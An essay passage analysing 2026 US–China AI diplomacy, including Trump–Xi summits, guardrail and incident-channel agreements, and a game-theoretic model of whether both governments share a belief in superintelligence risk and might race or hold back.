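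On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In the running example's terms, he was describing a side with a high g and a low c.

A made-up example shows how such remarks could affect a rival. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the American president is alarmed. They think an alarmed president would call the danger a hoax one time in ten, and an unalarmed one six times in ten. After hearing him call it a hoax, they put the chance that he is alarmed at 14 percent, well below the 40 percent needed for restraint when c is 40.

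Chinese readers could also see that American developers were worried. On 10 September, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported at length on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", 2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such advanced systems. Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction also drew attention in China, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Chinese officials therefore had reason to think that leading American developers were alarmed and that the president was not.

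Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It says the next round of the dialogue is due in November. Both governments announced the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. By agreeing to these measures, each government acknowledged that the other sees some risks. But Xinhua's summary does not mention loss of control or say how bad either government thinks a disaster would be.

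The White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term and gave regulators 60 days to define it. If American officials call any AI "super intelligence", a president who says he has discussed superintelligence may not have discussed the far more capable systems that researchers fear.

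In November, a few days before the presidents met again, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's own view, not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. An American analyst could therefore overestimate how alarmed the Chinese leadership is.

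When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both governments to deal with AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Around the same time, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

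The remark about guardrails matters because Trump was describing what both leaders wanted. It would matter more if Xi had publicly said the same, but jacquesthibs found that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. In the made-up example, suppose Chinese officials think an alarmed president is twice as likely as an unalarmed one to talk about joint guardrails. The remark would then raise their estimate of the chance that Trump is alarmed from 14 percent to only 25 percent.

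Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a more specific agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments could keep this promise and still develop AI at full speed.

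BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit where the two countries discussed guardrails. The US government might have done this to gain time because it feared an unsafe Chinese system, or simply because it wanted to win. Chinese officials cannot tell which from the restrictions alone.

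The table shows which level of the chain the two governments had reached, judging by published accounts of the summits and related statements.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Has the leader said that AI could cause a catastrophe? | No, he has dismissed such warnings | Not explicitly, but he wants humans to stay in control |
| Has anyone close to power said so? | Heads of leading AI companies | The Party's theory journal |
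| Has the leader said that the other leader is worried? | Only indirectly, by saying that both want guardrails | No |
| Have the two leaders jointly named the danger? | No, only "risks" | No, only "risks" |

### Is there a race at all?

The US and Chinese governments may both fear a race that hardly exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is far from clear that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which the paper compares to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats.

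The paper also finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. It finds no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The evidence against this view comes mainly from Chinese companies. Alibaba has plans for superintelligence, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, not superintelligence. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* that the heads of American laboratories have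 written a series of essays about what could go wrong, while their Chinese counterparts have not.

Chinese companies are clearly competing to build more capable AI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. There is more evidence that the US wants to race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and Trump wants to keep the American lead.

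Believing that the other side will race can also start a race. Suppose American officials wrongly think China has only a 30 percent chance of holding back. If c is 40, they race. Chinese officials then see faster American development and the chip restrictions, which give them a reason to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of this danger.

This complicates efforts to make the danger common knowledge. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction neither fears it nor tries to build it, so both g and c are close to zero. If others convince that government that superintelligence could threaten human survival, it may also conclude that whoever controls superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. The warning makes restraint easier only if it raises c more than it raises g.

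### Those who do not expect a catastrophe

The strongest arguments against expecting catastrophe are more careful than Trump's. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is assumed to be something nobody can currently conceive of. He also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligent attackers. Other sceptics point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao notes that huge spending on AI has brought few broad productivity gains outside the information technology sector. If AI changes the world this slowly, people may have time to notice and correct problems. Some critics add that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

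Sceptics can also point out that experts disagree widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, ten times the median forecast of extinction that Roussel and colleagues cite. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, so they may reflect temperament as much as evidence.

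*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and gives the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Jiang also thinks today's models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with systems that overturn mathematical conjectures. His point about productivity is stronger, but developers could lose control of a system in the laboratory long before AI transformed the economy. If Irving is right that the answers will come too late, the evidence that would convince sceptics may also come too late to help.

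Surveys show widespread concern, but not a consensus. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A 2023 poll cited by Roussel and colleagues found 43 percent of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The questions in these last two polls differed, so the results do not measure a trend. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. None of these surveys measured what government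 leaders believe.

A sceptic can prevent common belief in the danger even if the sceptic is wrong about AI. In Lewis's account, a public event creates common knowledge only if people know that they draw the same conclusion from it. When an AI executive warns of extinction, one listener may take the warning as evidence of danger, while another takes it as a company's request for protection from competitors. Each knows that the other heard the warning, but they still do not share a reason to hold back.

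Public disbelief may also be more credible than public alarm. A side that isn't alarmed gains by claiming to be, but an alarmed side generally has no reason to feign disbelief, because that would encourage its rival to race. A leader might still feign disbelief when really addressing voters or investors, or in a game of Chicken, where hiding fear is an advantage. Otherwise, Chinese officials have more reason to believe Trump when he dismisses the danger than when he talks about guardrails.

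Some forms of cooperation do not require both sides to expect a catastrophe. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel for AI incidents within two weeks of Trump's remarks in Ireland. A government that thinks extinction is impossible may still want to know whether a cyberattack by an AI system was an accident.
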